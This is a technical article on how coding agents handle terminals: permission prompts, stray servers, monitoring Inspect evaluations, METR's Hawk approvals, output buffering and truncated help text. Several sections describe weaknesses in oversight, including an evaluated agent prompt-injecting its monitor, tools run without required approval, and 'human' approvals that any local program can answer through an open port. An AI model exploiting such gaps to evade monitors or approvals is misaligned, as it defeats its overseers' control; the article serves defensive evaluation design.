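A human checkpoint does little if people approve everything. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Most commands are harmless, so these rates alone don't show carelessness. But the same article describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% rejected it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

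The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Grigorev or Crane, and Anthropic was arguing for its classifier. Still, the gap is very large. Reports from real use also suggest that prompts fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will delete.

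Fatigue explains only part of this. Anthropic's testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fewer prompts would presumably help, but even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. *Approve What, Exactly?* reports a compatible result from a simulation with assumed levels of fatigue, where showing fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered.

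The content of the prompt probably matters as well. Most approval prompts in current products are one line showing the raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem (2026)*. When Claude Code instead presents plans for whole tasks, users reject 39% of them. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone.

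Designers can answer this objection by letting software screen routine commands and asking a person to confirm only the few that could do lasting damage, with their effects listed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. None of these studies tests whether a list of effects helps people catch more dangerous commands, but Grigorev's experience suggests it might. Grigorev stopped Claude after seeing an unexpectedly long list of new resources, but let it continue about an hour later after seeing only the words `terraform destroy`.

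## Runs that expect someone to watch and press Ctrl+C: the Inspect evaluation framework

Some programs run until somebody stops them. A development server, which lets programmers view a website while they build it, keeps the terminal busy until the programmer presses Ctrl+C. Python includes a simple one:

`python3 -m http.server 8000`

This command serves the files in the current folder on port 8000, a numbered address on the machine, and waits for browsers to connect. Closing its standard input doesn't stop the server, because it never reads from it. It also has no option to finish early, as Vitest does with `--run`, because a server has to keep running to be useful.

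An agent that starts a server this way waits for a command that won't end, even though the server may have been ready after one second. When a person presses Ctrl+C, the terminal sends an interrupt to every foreground process, which normally includes both the server and the script that launched it. But if a harness responds to a timeout by killing only the process it started, the server can keep running with no terminal attached and its port still occupied.

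### Development servers that agents lose track of

A reply in the forum thread *Cursor occupying ports and not freeing up* describes a known issue in the code editor Cursor, which kills the agent's terminal but leaves the development server running. The suggested workaround is to find the process holding the port and kill it by hand. In another thread, *Agent Is Unaware of Existing Terminal Processes*, a user already had a server on port 3000 when the agent started a second one on 3001 and later a third on 3002. Each start succeeded, so nothing prompted the agent to look for the earlier servers.

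Leftover servers can mislead the programmer too. One user in *FastAPI run from agent mode left open* lost one to two hours to invisible copies of their site that the agent had left running. Changes to the page's styling appeared in the browser but changes to the server's code didn't, presumably because an old copy was still answering requests. The failure is silent because the site loads normally and a correct fix appears not to work. The thread's first poster had found a server that kept running even after the editor was closed.

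Three forum threads are too few to show how common this is, but web framework developers have seen it often enough to change their tools. Phillips, Stoppa and Kane report in *Astro 7.0* that agents hang on the development server, start duplicate servers and leave stray processes behind. When agents handled Astro's own bug reports automatically, they sometimes spent more time struggling with servers than testing code.

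In March 2026, Next.js (2026) began recording a running server's process ID, port and address in a lock file. A second `next dev` in the same folder now stops with an error that lists these details, so the agent can connect to the existing server. But the only command in the message is `kill`, which would end a server that the user may have started and still be using.

In Astro 7, released in June, `astro dev` automatically puts the server in the background when it detects that an agent is running it. The command returns once the server can accept requests, and prints the address and process number. If a server is already running, a second start returns that server's details instead of starting another. The agent can then use `astro dev status` and `astro dev logs` instead of looking at the window, and `astro dev stop` instead of Ctrl+C. According to Astro's *CLI Commands*, `stop` signals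 the server to exit and kills it if it hasn't exited within five seconds. Aspire, Microsoft's toolkit for running applications made of several parts, has a similar detached mode, which Microsoft (2026) recommends for coding agents among others.

Astro's `stop` also succeeds silently when there is no server to stop, so an agent that has lost track of its processes doesn't get a needless error. Since version 7.1, however, users can start a server with `--ignore-lock`, and `stop`, `status` and `logs` don't track servers started this way, so `astro dev stop` would presumably succeed while the server keeps running. Astro rejects this option when it has detected an agent, so the problem mostly affects servers that people start themselves. Phillips and colleagues give no figures on whether agents now hang less often.

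### Inspect and the two agents in an evaluation

A long test run can be in many more states than a development server, which is mostly either up or down, and several of those states look the same from outside. Inspect is an open-source framework for testing language models, developed by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and Meridian Labs, according to the institute's *Inspect*. In Inspect, a task is a set of test problems, called samples, with a method for scoring the answers. A sample that gives an agent work to do can run for hours.

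Inspect normally shows its progress on screen to the person who started the run, who can press Ctrl+C to end it. Coding agents now do some of the work of starting and watching runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Running Evals* refers users to a package for having coding agents oversee evaluations and to a plugin that teaches agents to launch runs in the background and catch stalls early. In such a run, the evaluated agent works on the samples, while the monitoring agent launches the run and follows its progress.

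The developers added a control channel on 15 June 2026 to let other programs follow a run, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026). Each run opens a socket, a connection point for other programs. The `inspect ctl` commands use it to report on the run or change it, and all of them can return JSON, according to the institute's *Control Channel*. Only the user who started the run can connect, and only from the same machine.

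The early versions also had some silent failures. Until 29 June, a run that was too busy to respond disappeared from the list of running tasks, so a monitoring agent could conclude that it had ended. The command now retries up to eight times before failing with a non-zero exit code. Later, a new version of FastAPI, a software library that Inspect uses, removed an internal function, which silently disabled the control channel. The developers fixed this on 28 July.

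### Launching a run and learning how it ended

Suppose an agent starts an evaluation, immediately runs `inspect ctl task list` and gets an empty list. The run may not have opened its socket yet, it may have opened the socket but not registered any tasks, or it may already have failed. At first, agents could only wait and try again.

Since 17 July, a run started with `--json` prints a launch record, one line of JSON that contains the process number and the location of the socket. Inspect prints it after the socket is open and before any work on the tasks begins. From then on, an empty list can only mean that the run has not registered its tasks yet. If the process exits without printing a launch record, the launch failed, and the reason is on standard error. The exception is a group of evaluations whose tasks are all already complete, for which Inspect usually prints only the final record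 because nothing needs to run. Inspect redirects all other text to standard error, including the output of programs that the tasks start, so that it doesn't mix with the records.

The launch record also shows whether anyone can monitor the run. If Inspect can't open the socket, it normally carries on without a control channel, and the record's `control` field is then `null`. An agent that checks this field won't mistake an unmonitored run for one that has no tasks.

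A run started with `--json` still occupies the terminal until it finishes. The `--detach` option, added on the same day, starts it in the background, where it keeps running after the shell or the agent's session ends. The launching command waits for the socket to open, then prints the launch record and returns zero. If the socket doesn't open, the command kills the evaluation, because nobody could monitor it. Pressing Ctrl+C during the wait also kills the evaluation. A non-zero exit code therefore means that no evaluation is running in the background, so the agent doesn't have to search for stray processes. The UK AI Security Institute provides a paragraph on this procedure for users to paste into their agent's instruction file, including an instruction never to consider a run launched before reading the launch record.

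A detached run's process disappears from the listings whether the run crashes or finishes normally. On a normal finish, Inspect writes a done record as the last line of an output file, whose path is in the launch record. If the process is gone and the file has no done record, the run crashed, and the file holds the error messages. The number of completed samples can't replace the done record, because a cancelled task also ends with fewer completed samples than planned.

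An agent that needs to query the run after the evaluation ends can ask Inspect to keep the process alive until somebody releases it. Inspect then writes the done record only on release. If the agent's session ends first, everyone may forget to release the process, which then stays alive indefinitely.

`inspect eval` returns a non-zero exit code if the run crashes, but it returns zero if a task fails. The failure appears only in the done record, where that task's status is `"error"`, so an agent that checks only the exit code will report a failed evaluation as a success. The developers distinguish between a crash of the run and an error in a task, which makes sense for a program that may run dozens of tasks. The related command `inspect eval-set` does return a non-zero code when a task fails. With `--detach`, a zero exit code arrives before the evaluation has produced any results and means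 only that the launch succeeded.

A status of success doesn't guarantee that every sample ran. An operator can end a task early in a way that scores the samples in progress and abandons those that haven't started. The task still ends normally, but its log omits the abandoned samples. Until 3 September, Inspect treated such logs as complete. If someone reran the same evaluation set to fill the gaps, Inspect reused the log and never ran the missing samples. A reader can detect the gap by comparing the number of completed samples with the total.

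### Counts in the screen footer and samples that looked idle

Inspect's screen display has a footer that counts the requests a model refuses and the retries after rate limits or network errors. A refusal can lower a model's score even if the model could have solved the problem, and many retries may explain why a run is slow. A detached run has no screen display, so an agent monitoring one did not see either count.

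Since 9 August, `inspect ctl task list` has reported both counts for each task during the run. This is more useful than the footer, which gives one total for the whole process even if the process is running several tasks. But an event that occurs outside any sample still counts only towards the footer's total.

The list of samples gives the time since each running sample last showed activity. A long gap may mean the sample has stalled, but some model providers send nothing until a response is complete, so a healthy call can also appear idle for minutes. Since 4 August, the list has also named the operation in progress. For example, `generating 6:51` means the model has been working on a response for nearly seven minutes.

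That change did not help with samples waiting for a person. The creator of an evaluation can require human approval before certain tool calls, such as shell commands. Inspect waits for the approval before it records the tool call, so the transcript of a waiting sample showed no operation in progress, and the sample looked the same as one that had stalled.

A monitoring agent could easily have made this worse, because the institute instructs such agents to inspect stalled samples and cancel them if necessary. By default, Inspect scores a cancelled sample on the work done so far, so the evaluated agent could have received a low score for a problem that it was still waiting for permission to solve. Since 30 August, the list has shown the tool's name and the length of the wait, for example `approval: bash 6:12`. Questions from the evaluated agent to a person appear in a similar form.

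This only helps if a person or program checks the list. The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Intervention* describes notifications that Inspect can send by Slack, text message or email when an approval or a question is waiting. They are off unless the user turns them on for that evaluation.

### Pausing, draining and cancelling

A person who presses Ctrl+C at a terminal is usually asking for everything to stop. With the control channel, an operator can choose what happens to samples that are running and to samples that are still in the queue:

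| Command | Samples in the queue | Samples already running | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `task pause` | Wait | Continue to their normal end | The task can resume |
| `task pause --now` | Wait | Stop at their next call to a model | The task can resume |
| `task drain` | Inspect abandons them | Continue to their normal end | The task completes |
| `task cancel --action score` | Inspect abandons them | Inspect scores the work done so far | The task completes |
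| `task cancel` | Do not start | Inspect interrupts them and keeps their transcripts | The task ends with an error |

Pausing suits a temporary problem, such as an outage at a model provider. Draining is for an operator who has enough results but doesn't want to waste the work already under way. It can take a long time, because samples that are already running are allowed to finish, even if one needs another hour. The task list marks the task as draining because it could otherwise look stalled. A paused run never finishes by itself, so an agent that waits for its done record will wait until somebody resumes or cancels the run.

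Despite its name, `pause --now` stops a sample only when it next calls a model, so a shell command that the evaluated agent has already started keeps running. This is fine if the operator wants to stop spending money, but not if they are worried about what the command is doing.

Cancelling a hung tool call may not stop it either. Since 30 August, operators have been able to use `inspect ctl sample cancel-tool-call` to cancel a single hung call and let the rest of the sample continue. The cancellation is cooperative, so it takes effect only when the running code reaches a point where it checks for such requests. Code waiting for a reply from elsewhere normally stops at once, but a function running in a separate thread, or cleanup code that the programmer has protected from interruption, may never check.

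In that case Inspect continues to list the call as pending, with `cancel_requested` set to `true`, and a second request has no effect because the first is still outstanding. An accepted request doesn't prove that the tool has stopped, so an agent has to read the list again and, if the call is still there, cancel the whole sample or, as a last resort, kill the process. A program may also ignore Ctrl+C, but a person at a terminal sees that the prompt hasn't come back.

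The evaluated agent isn't told that an operator intervened. It receives the ordinary timeout message, "Command timed out before completing." Agents often retry after a timeout, so it may run the same command again. That is harmless if the command hung because of a broken connection, but if the operator wanted to prevent the command from running, cancelling the sample would be the better choice.

The commands guard against some mistakes by the monitoring agent. The agent must name the task it wants to cancel or drain, even if only one is running. If the name matches several tasks, the command returns an error that lists them. Both commands also have a dry run, which for a drain reports how many samples would finish and how many Inspect would abandon. Sending the same cancel request twice does no further damage.

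### Logged changes and withheld text

An operator can also change the settings of a running evaluation, for instance to raise the number of tokens a sample may use or to reduce the load on a provider. If an operator doubles a model's token limit halfway through a test, the model may solve more problems, and a reader who knows only the original settings would misjudge it. Since 28 July, Inspect has recorded each change in the evaluation's log, with the old and new values, the time, an author and, if the operator gives one, a reason. The UK AI Security Institute recommends always giving a reason, so that a later reader can tell a deliberate change from an accidental one.

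The author field is less reliable. By default, Inspect uses the name in the current user's Git settings, or else the account name, so a monitoring agent that runs on a researcher's laptop will normally sign its changes with the researcher's name. The agent can supply its own name with `--author`, but someone has to tell it to. Inspect's logs of other interventions have the same limitation. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a message sent to a running agent appears in the transcript with the source "operator", which identifies the channel it came through but not whether a person wrote it.

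The other main provision protects the monitoring agent from prompt injection by the evaluated agent. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model will read, in the hope that the model will follow them. An evaluated agent controls a lot of text, including its replies, the commands it runs and their output, and error messages can contain such text too. For example, it could print a line telling any monitor to raise the token limit, which the monitoring agent has a command to do.

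On 16 August, when the control channel was two months old, the developers changed its commands to return only basic facts about a sample by default, such as its status, the time and tokens used, and the names of the tools called. A monitoring agent now has to add `--content` to read the sample's text. An agent that never does so, and can't get the text another way, can't fall for instructions in it. This is a stronger protection than a warning in the agent's instructions, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

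The drawback is that the monitoring agent can see that a sample has called `bash` but not which command it ran. That is enough to find stalls and control costs, but not to notice that the evaluated agent is cheating or doing something dangerous. A monitor needs to read the transcript to catch those problems, and the institute advises running such a monitor in a sandbox or limiting what it can do. It would therefore be sensible to use separate monitors, so that none can both read transcripts and change the run.

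The institute's instructions for coding agents don't fully maintain this separation. In the last step, the agent reads the results from the evaluation's log, which also contains the transcripts. The agent is safe if it extracts only the scores, but if it opens the transcripts to find out why a score is low, it reads everything the evaluated agent wrote. The output file that the agent reads after a crash may also contain some of this text, because stray output from the tasks ends up there.

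Text from an evaluated agent could also change what an operator sees in a terminal, because terminals interpret certain character sequences as commands, for example to move the cursor or clear a line. Since 21 August, `inspect ctl` has made these sequences harmless before displaying the text.

### Hawk: "human" approvals that a script can answer

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, uses a system called Hawk to run Inspect evaluations on remote machines. METR's *Babysitting Evals (ACP Control Channel)* explains how to connect to a running evaluation to watch it, approve or reject tool calls, send messages and cancel samples. ACP is the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for controlling running agents. Inspect supports it separately from `inspect ctl`.

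The example configuration assigns all tool calls whose names begin with `bash` to an approver named `human` and lets all other calls proceed automatically. When the evaluated agent tries to run a shell command, the sample stops until someone answers. By default it waits indefinitely, but the user can set a timeout, after which Hawk rejects the call. A person can answer in a terminal or on a web page, including on a phone.

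But METR's instructions are addressed to "you (or an agent acting for you)", and a program can answer through the same channel. It receives a request containing the command and replies with one of the options, such as `approve`. METR supplies a sample program that approves every request by default and rejects them all when run with `--deny`.

The sample program demonstrates the protocol, and METR doesn't suggest using it to supervise dangerous agents. But it means that an approval may not come from a person. The word `human` in the configuration ensures only that the tool call waits for an answer. The reply contains the chosen option but doesn't identify who chose it, and a program can give any name when it connects. If a researcher leaves the sample program running, the configuration still requires human approval for every shell command, although nobody has read one. In one respect this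 is worse than a configuration that approves everything automatically, because anyone reading that configuration could see that approval was automatic.

Having another model answer approval requests may be reasonable, since Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. But the approving model has to read the proposed command, which the evaluated agent wrote, so it is open to prompt injection in a way that a monitor restricted to Inspect's default output is not. Readers of the results also need to know whether the approver was human or automated. Giving the two kinds separate names would help if the system checked the difference, for instance by accepting human approvals only from a device that the agent can't use.

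Hawk's access control doesn't make this distinction. The remote side checks that the user has logged in and has permission to change the run. But on the user's machine, the connection opens a port that requires no login. Any program that can reach this port, including a coding agent in another window, can approve tool calls with the user's authority.

Approval also fails if the evaluated agent can bypass it or if the approver sees something other than what will run. The UK AI Security Institute has fixed both kinds of defect in Inspect. Until 2 September, an agent in a sandbox could run certain tools without the required approval by calling the service behind them directly. Until 28 October, Inspect could show the approver different arguments from those the tool received, because it had not yet checked them or had converted them differently. Even an attentive person could therefore have approved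 the wrong action.

Hawk's `hawk watch` command does show when samples are waiting, with a line such as "Waiting on a human: shard 1 (2)". A shard is one of several workers that share an evaluation, and the number in brackets counts the waiting samples. If Hawk can't read a worker's waiting list, it reports the failure but lists that worker's samples as running. Like Inspect's empty task list, a 404 error when a program tries to connect is ambiguous, because the run either hasn't started or has already finished. The program should try again in the first case and give up in the second, and METR advises checking `hawk watch` to tell which applies.

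The connection command, `hawk acp <run-id> --no-launch --local-port 4444`, still prints the address it is listening on and then runs until somebody presses Ctrl+C. METR tells users to run it in the background from scripts, but an agent that misses this advice will wait for it to finish, just as it would for a development server. If the agent's harness then moves the command to the background and the agent never stops it, the port stays open, and other programs on the machine can still approve tool calls through it.

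## Output held in a buffer while the command runs

A person who runs a long program at a terminal sees each progress line as soon as the program prints it. When an agent runs the same program, those lines may take half an hour or more to appear because they collect in a buffer, memory where the program holds output before passing it on.

Programs buffer output to run faster, because each write goes through the operating system and a single write of 8,192 bytes takes much less work than two hundred short ones. The delay would annoy someone reading at a terminal, so most programs first use `isatty` to check whether they are writing to one. *Why pipes sometimes get "stuck"* (Evans, 2024) explains that `grep` and many other tools send each line immediately if their standard output leads to a terminal, and otherwise wait until they have about 8 KB.

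The effect is easy to reproduce on Linux:

`timeout 5 python3 -c "import time; print('step 1'); time.sleep(60)" | cat`

Here `timeout` ends the program after five seconds and nothing appears, although Python ran the `print` almost immediately. Without `| cat`, the text appears at once. It also appears with `python3 -u`, which turns off buffering.

### The rules in C and Python

Many command-line tools print through the C library, which has three buffering modes, according to the Linux manual's *setbuf(3)*. An unbuffered stream passes text on immediately, a line-buffered stream holds it until the end of a line, and a block-buffered stream holds it until a block is full. Standard output is line-buffered at a terminal and block-buffered everywhere else. Standard error is unbuffered by default. Block size varies, and GNU's *Controlling Which Kind of Buffering* guarantees only that the library's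 standard size, `BUFSIZ`, is at least 256 bytes and suits the system.

Python keeps its own buffers but follows similar rules. Its standard output is line-buffered in interactive use and otherwise block-buffered like an ordinary file, according to CPython's *always use line-buffering for sys.stderr*. Standard error has been line-buffered in both cases since Python 3.9.

The size of Python's blocks has recently changed. Morotti, in *IO performance improvement, increase io.DEFAULT_BUFFER_SIZE to 128k*, raised the default from 8 KB to 128 KB. *各言語 i/o buffer相当のデフォルトサイズ* (2025), a comparison of programming languages, lists the larger size for version 3.15, which Python released on 9 October 2026. This line prints the default of the installed version, 8192 or 131072:

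`python3 -c "import io; print(io.DEFAULT_BUFFER_SIZE)"`

Programming languages differ in whether they buffer output sent to a pipe. In *Some programming languages buffer stdout and some don't*, Evans tested versions of a program that prints "hello" every second, piping the output of each. The Python, Ruby, C and Perl versions showed nothing, while those in Go, Rust, Java, JavaScript and several other languages printed every second. The C++ version also printed every second, but in C++ the result depends on how the programmer ends each line.

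No timer empties the buffer if the program stops writing (Sun, 2023, *Bug 3.11.x behavioral, open file buffers not flushed til file closed*). The program normally empties it on exit, so an agent gets all the text if its command finishes in time. The text may arrive out of order, though. If a program prints "loading" to standard output and then "failed" to standard error, a harness that merges the two streams can receive "failed" first.

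### A training script with a ten-minute limit

Suppose a script trains a model and prints a 40-byte progress line every 10 seconds. With an 8,192-byte buffer, the 205th line fills the buffer and triggers the first write, about 34 minutes into the run. With a 128 KB buffer, the first write comes after 3,277 lines, just over nine hours into the run.

If an agent runs the script in Claude Code with the longest time limit, the command times out after ten minutes. By then the script has printed 60 lines, or 2,400 bytes, all of which are still in the buffer. The agent sees a timeout and no output, just as it would if the script had frozen on its first line. An agent that has read the source code has even more reason to suspect a hang, because 60 lines should have appeared by then.

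The script keeps running in the background, but its output file stays empty for another 24 minutes. If the agent kills the script after half an hour, it loses all the training since the last saved copy of the model, if there is one. It may also lose the 180 progress lines that would have shown the script was working. A supervisor who later finds the file empty will have reason to believe the agent's report that the script hung.

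Whether buffered lines are written out or lost depends on how the process ends. Python normally treats Ctrl+C as an exception and writes out its buffers before exiting. The terminate signal, which `kill` sends by default, ends a Python script without writing them out unless the script handles that signal. No program can handle signal 9, so any lines still in the buffer are lost. Evans found that the network monitor `tcpdump` writes out its buffer on a terminate signal, but that pressing Ctrl+C on `tcpdump` piped into `grep` loses the text.

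CLI Agent Spec's *OS Output Buffer Deadlock* describes the same symptom, in which an agent receives nothing for four minutes and then 240 lines at once. It wrongly says that the operating system's kernel holds the waiting text. The text is still in the program's own buffer, so a harness can't get it by reading the pipe more often. Once the program has written text to the pipe, the harness can read it even if the program then terminates.

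### Filters, full pipes and progress bars

An agent can shorten a long log by adding a filter, as in `python3 -u train.py | tail -20`. But even with `-u`, `tail` prints nothing until its input ends, because any new line would change which twenty are last. `sort` has to wait for a similar reason. Sending the full output to a file works better, because the agent can then run `tail` on the file at any time to see the latest lines.

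`grep` can print matches as it finds them, but it buffers them when it writes to a pipe. When Evans watched a slow log through two `grep` commands in a row, the second received nothing because the first was still filling its buffer. `grep --line-buffered` and `sed -u` prevent this, but Evans found no such option for `cut`.

Pipes also have a limited capacity, 65,536 bytes on a typical Linux system. When a pipe is full, the next write normally blocks until a process reads from the other end, according to the Linux manual's *pipe(7)*. In an example from Python etc's *Communication with subprocess*, a child program writes 300,000 bytes to standard error and then one line to standard output. Its parent reads only standard output and waits for that line. The child blocks less than a quarter of the way through its error output because the pipe is full, so neither program can continue.

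In this case the program really has stopped, so waiting longer won't help. A harness with this defect can pass every test with short output and then hang on a build that prints many warnings. Python's *asyncio subprocess* warns about the problem and recommends the `communicate` function, which keeps reading while the program runs but returns the text only at the end, so the harness can't pass on progress. Sending output to a file, as Claude Code does, avoids the deadlock.

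CLI Agent Spec's sample code for detecting silent programs contains the same defect. It opens pipes for standard output and standard error but reads only standard output. A tool that writes enough warnings to standard error will block until the sample code kills it, after five minutes by default.

A pipe can also cut output short without a hang. *Node.js, pipes, and disappearing bytes* (2024) describes a command that wrote 2,319 lines to a file but only 1,394 through a pipe. The program probably exited before it had finished writing. The JSON tool `jq` reported that the data broke off, but the line counter `wc` returned 1,394, and an agent would have no reason to doubt that number.

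Progress bars cause trouble because they redraw one line. After each update the program prints a carriage return, which moves the cursor back to the start of the line so that the next update overwrites the previous one. *Python output buffering* describes an animation of this kind that, when sent through a pipe, showed nothing for a long time and then only its final state. If a harness passes on the raw text instead, the agent gets every update. An 80-character bar redrawn ten times a second produces 48,000 characters a minute. Claude Code's limit is about 30,000, so the result printed after the bar may be missing from the preview.

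### gptme: output without a final newline

An agent's harness can also be at fault. For months, the harness of gptme, an open-source agent that runs in a terminal, discarded text that programs had delivered correctly. In *The Silent Data Loss Bug in Agent Shell Tooling*, Bob (2026) reports finding the bug during "a routine autonomous session", so Bob is apparently an agent running on gptme.

gptme's shell tool needs to know when a command has finished. After each command it prints a marker containing the exit code and the words `END_OF_COMMAND_OUTPUT`, then reads the output line by line until it finds the marker. This works if the command's output ends with a newline. `printf "yes"` doesn't print one, so the marker ends up on the same line:

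`yesReturnCode:0 END_OF_COMMAND_OUTPUT`

The tool treated the whole line, including the "yes", as the marker and threw it away, so the agent received an empty result with exit code zero. Bob gives the example of an agent that reads a setting from a file with no final newline, gets nothing instead of "production", and uses the defaults. A longer file would lose only its last line, which is harder to notice because the rest looks normal.

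The fix keeps any text that comes before the marker, and takes eleven lines of code for Unix and another eleven for Windows. An existing test covered this kind of output, but its check was too loose to detect the missing text. Bob doesn't report any harm from the bug in real use. A tool's author could have avoided the bug by always printing a final newline, but couldn't have known that gptme required one.

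### Remedies and their costs

The simplest fix for the training script is to flush the buffer after each progress line, with `print(..., flush=True)`. This adds one write every ten seconds, which is negligible. The script can instead switch standard output to line buffering with `sys.stdout.reconfigure(line_buffering=True)`; C programs can use `setvbuf`. CLI Agent Spec calls for command-line frameworks to do this at startup whenever there is no terminal. Line buffering slows programs that print millions of short lines, and it doesn't help while a program prints nothing.

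For long silent steps, CLI Agent Spec requires a status line, every ten seconds by default, with the current step and the time elapsed. The status lines need line buffering too. The spec's sample line is 94 bytes, so without it an 8 KB buffer would hold the first line for nearly 15 minutes.

At that rate the status lines also exceed Claude Code's output limit within an hour and can crowd out the result. If they share standard output with a JSON result, a caller that expects a single JSON document will fail to parse the output, as CLI Agent Spec's own sample code would. Standard error is a better place for status lines. They should also report progress, such as the number of files processed, because a separate timer can keep printing "running" after the work has stalled. Inspect avoids the extra text by reporting activity only when someone asks.

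A log on disk survives the end of the agent's session, and the agent can read as much of it as it needs. But redirecting output to a file doesn't turn off buffering, so the log can stay empty for as long as a pipe would. Python's `logging` module writes out each message immediately, but `print` doesn't. The agent also has to know where the log is and check that it belongs to the current run, since an old log from a successful run would mislead it.

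If the tool's author does nothing, the harness or the agent can still change how the program runs:

| Remedy | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| `python3 -u` or `PYTHONUNBUFFERED=1` | More writes, so heavy output is slower | Programs in other languages |
| `stdbuf -o0` before the command | More writes | Python, programs with the C library built in, and sometimes macOS |
| `unbuffer` before the command | Colours and other terminal behaviour return | Programs that then wait for a keypress |

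A harness can set `PYTHONUNBUFFERED` for every command it runs, which would have fixed the training script without the agent having to know about buffering. The slowdown from unbuffered mode matters mainly for programs that write a lot. Morotti (2024) measured a three- to fivefold gain in speed from the larger buffer, which gives some idea of how much small writes can slow a program. Unbuffered mode has also lost text when a signal arrived during a very large `print` (Jacob, 2020, *Output of print() might get truncated in unbuffered mode*), though this is unlikely to affect a 40-byte line.

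No single setting turns off buffering in all programs. Evans suggests a standard environment variable, perhaps named `NO_BUFFER`, but the few such variables that exist, such as Python's, work only for particular languages or systems. Before killing a program that ignores them all, an agent has to look for other evidence that it is still working, such as a recently saved copy of the model or processor time that keeps rising in `ps`.

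## Warnings and help text that never reach the agent

A warning can disappear for good while the rest of the output looks complete, unlike buffered text, which usually arrives eventually. This happens when a program prints the warning only when it is connected to a terminal, or when the agent discards the stream carrying it. The warning may also come after the point where the agent or harness cuts off the output, or appear in another window, such as a browser's console.

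### Notices printed only at a terminal

GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, can search the issues (bug reports and requests) of the projects that GitHub hosts. Anyone with an account can try it:

`gh search issues "memory leak" --limit 5`

At a terminal, the issue list starts with the line "Showing 5 of N issues", where N is the total. Piping the output through `cat` removes that line but keeps the five results. In version 2.46, the code in Debian's *shared.go* prints the total only if the output goes to a terminal. The `--json` option returns the list of issues but also leaves out the total, although the program has already received it.

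The related command `gh issue list` fetches only 30 issues by default, according to GitHub's *gh issue list* documentation. An agent that counts the lines of output to count a project's open issues may therefore report 30 when there are hundreds. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) uses the term "silent amplification" for errors like this, in which a fairly harmless tool limit becomes a serious mistake once an agent treats partial output as complete.

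Agents can do without some terminal-only messages. CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests for software teams, drops spinners and update reminders when its command-line tool runs unattended (CircleCI, 2026). `gh` is a problem because it hides a fact about the result, as well as decoration, when its output isn't going to a terminal.

### Diagnostics that the agent throws away

Agents often add `2>/dev/null` to a search, which discards everything the program writes to standard error. They have a reason, since a search through many folders can print "Permission denied" hundreds of times. But the same option can hide the one message that matters. Anyone not logged in as the administrator can reproduce this:

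`mkdir -p logs/old; touch logs/old/crash.log; chmod 000 logs/old`

`find logs -name "*.log" 2>/dev/null`

The first line creates a log file in a folder and then makes the folder unreadable. The second prints nothing, as if there were no logs. Without `2>/dev/null`, `find` reports that it could not open `logs/old`.

`find` also returns 1 here, but according to Anthropic, Claude Code accepts 1 as a valid result from certain commands, including `find`. That makes sense for `grep`, but `find` returns 1 only after an error. If the agent pipes the output into another program, the agent normally loses `find`'s exit code as well.

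Theory Delta's *Error suppression patterns common in scripts will silently break your agent* (2026) recommends forbidding agents to use `2>/dev/null`. That would bring back the hundreds of "Permission denied" lines. A better option is to write the errors to a file with `2> errors.txt` and then count them.

A harness can discard diagnostics too. Claude Code's search tool used to return "No files found" when it couldn't interpret a search pattern, even if the text was in the files. To search for `interface{}`, a common expression in Go, an agent has to put a backslash before each brace. An agent that forgot would presumably have concluded that the code didn't contain it. Since version 2.1.208, the tool has returned an error with an explanation.

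### Why agents cut their own output

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, its context window, and the harness resends the whole conversation at every step. The agent can't know how long a command's output will be until the command has run, so adding `| head -40`, which keeps only the first 40 lines, is an easy precaution. *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026) lists `head` among the commands that agents use most often to explore code.

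Cutting tool output short usually saves little. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) examined 600 runs by coding agents and found a median tool output of only 118 to 286 tokens, depending on the model and harness. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Only about the top 1% of outputs were very long logs. The number of steps explained 84% of the variation in cost between runs, while the average size of the outputs explained only 4%. So a cut that forces the agent to run another command can easily cost more than it saves. The sample left out runs that reached their step limit, so it may understate how often agents struggle with huge logs.

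For text near the end, the cut can be costly in another way. `curl`, a program that fetches web pages, lists its options alphabetically:

`curl --help all | head -40`

The first 40 lines include `--connect-timeout` but not `--max-time`. An agent trying to limit the total download time may pick `--connect-timeout`, which limits only the connection time, so the download can still hang. Nothing in the output shows that `head` removed the better option. `tail` instead drops warnings that a program prints at the start, such as one about a missing settings file.

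### CircleCI's help pages

An engineer at CircleCI found a transcript in which Claude cut off the help text of the company's command-line tool. Claude had run `circleci run trigger --help | head -40`, which shows only the first 40 lines, although nobody had asked it to shorten the output. Steyert-Woods (2026), in *Your CLI docs are too long. Claude stopped reading them*, reports that Claude does this constantly and that the instructions for using the command came after line 40. CircleCI had rewritten the tool with agents in mind but had never limited the length of the help pages.

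Before editing anything, Steyert-Woods displayed the help pages of all 169 commands and checked whether each section finished within the first 40 lines. A table of options that started on line 38 and ran past line 40 didn't count as visible. The average page had 49 lines and the longest had 91. Agents copy the examples, but only 15% of the pages showed all their examples in the first 40 lines.

CircleCI first removed a banner, "Learn More" links and a table of four general options that every page repeated. This saved 17 lines a page, which alone would have brought the average page down to about 32 lines. The developers then put the options and examples ahead of the longer explanations, so that truncating the page would remove the explanations first. Finally, they deleted text that repeated the table of options, but kept every option and example. The page for `project trigger create` shrank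 from 91 lines to 42.

Every command's full list of options now fits in the first 40 lines of its help page, and about three-quarters of the pages also show their examples there. An automated test keeps new pages to 40 lines. Twenty-five commands that need more space have their own limits, which developers may lower but not raise.

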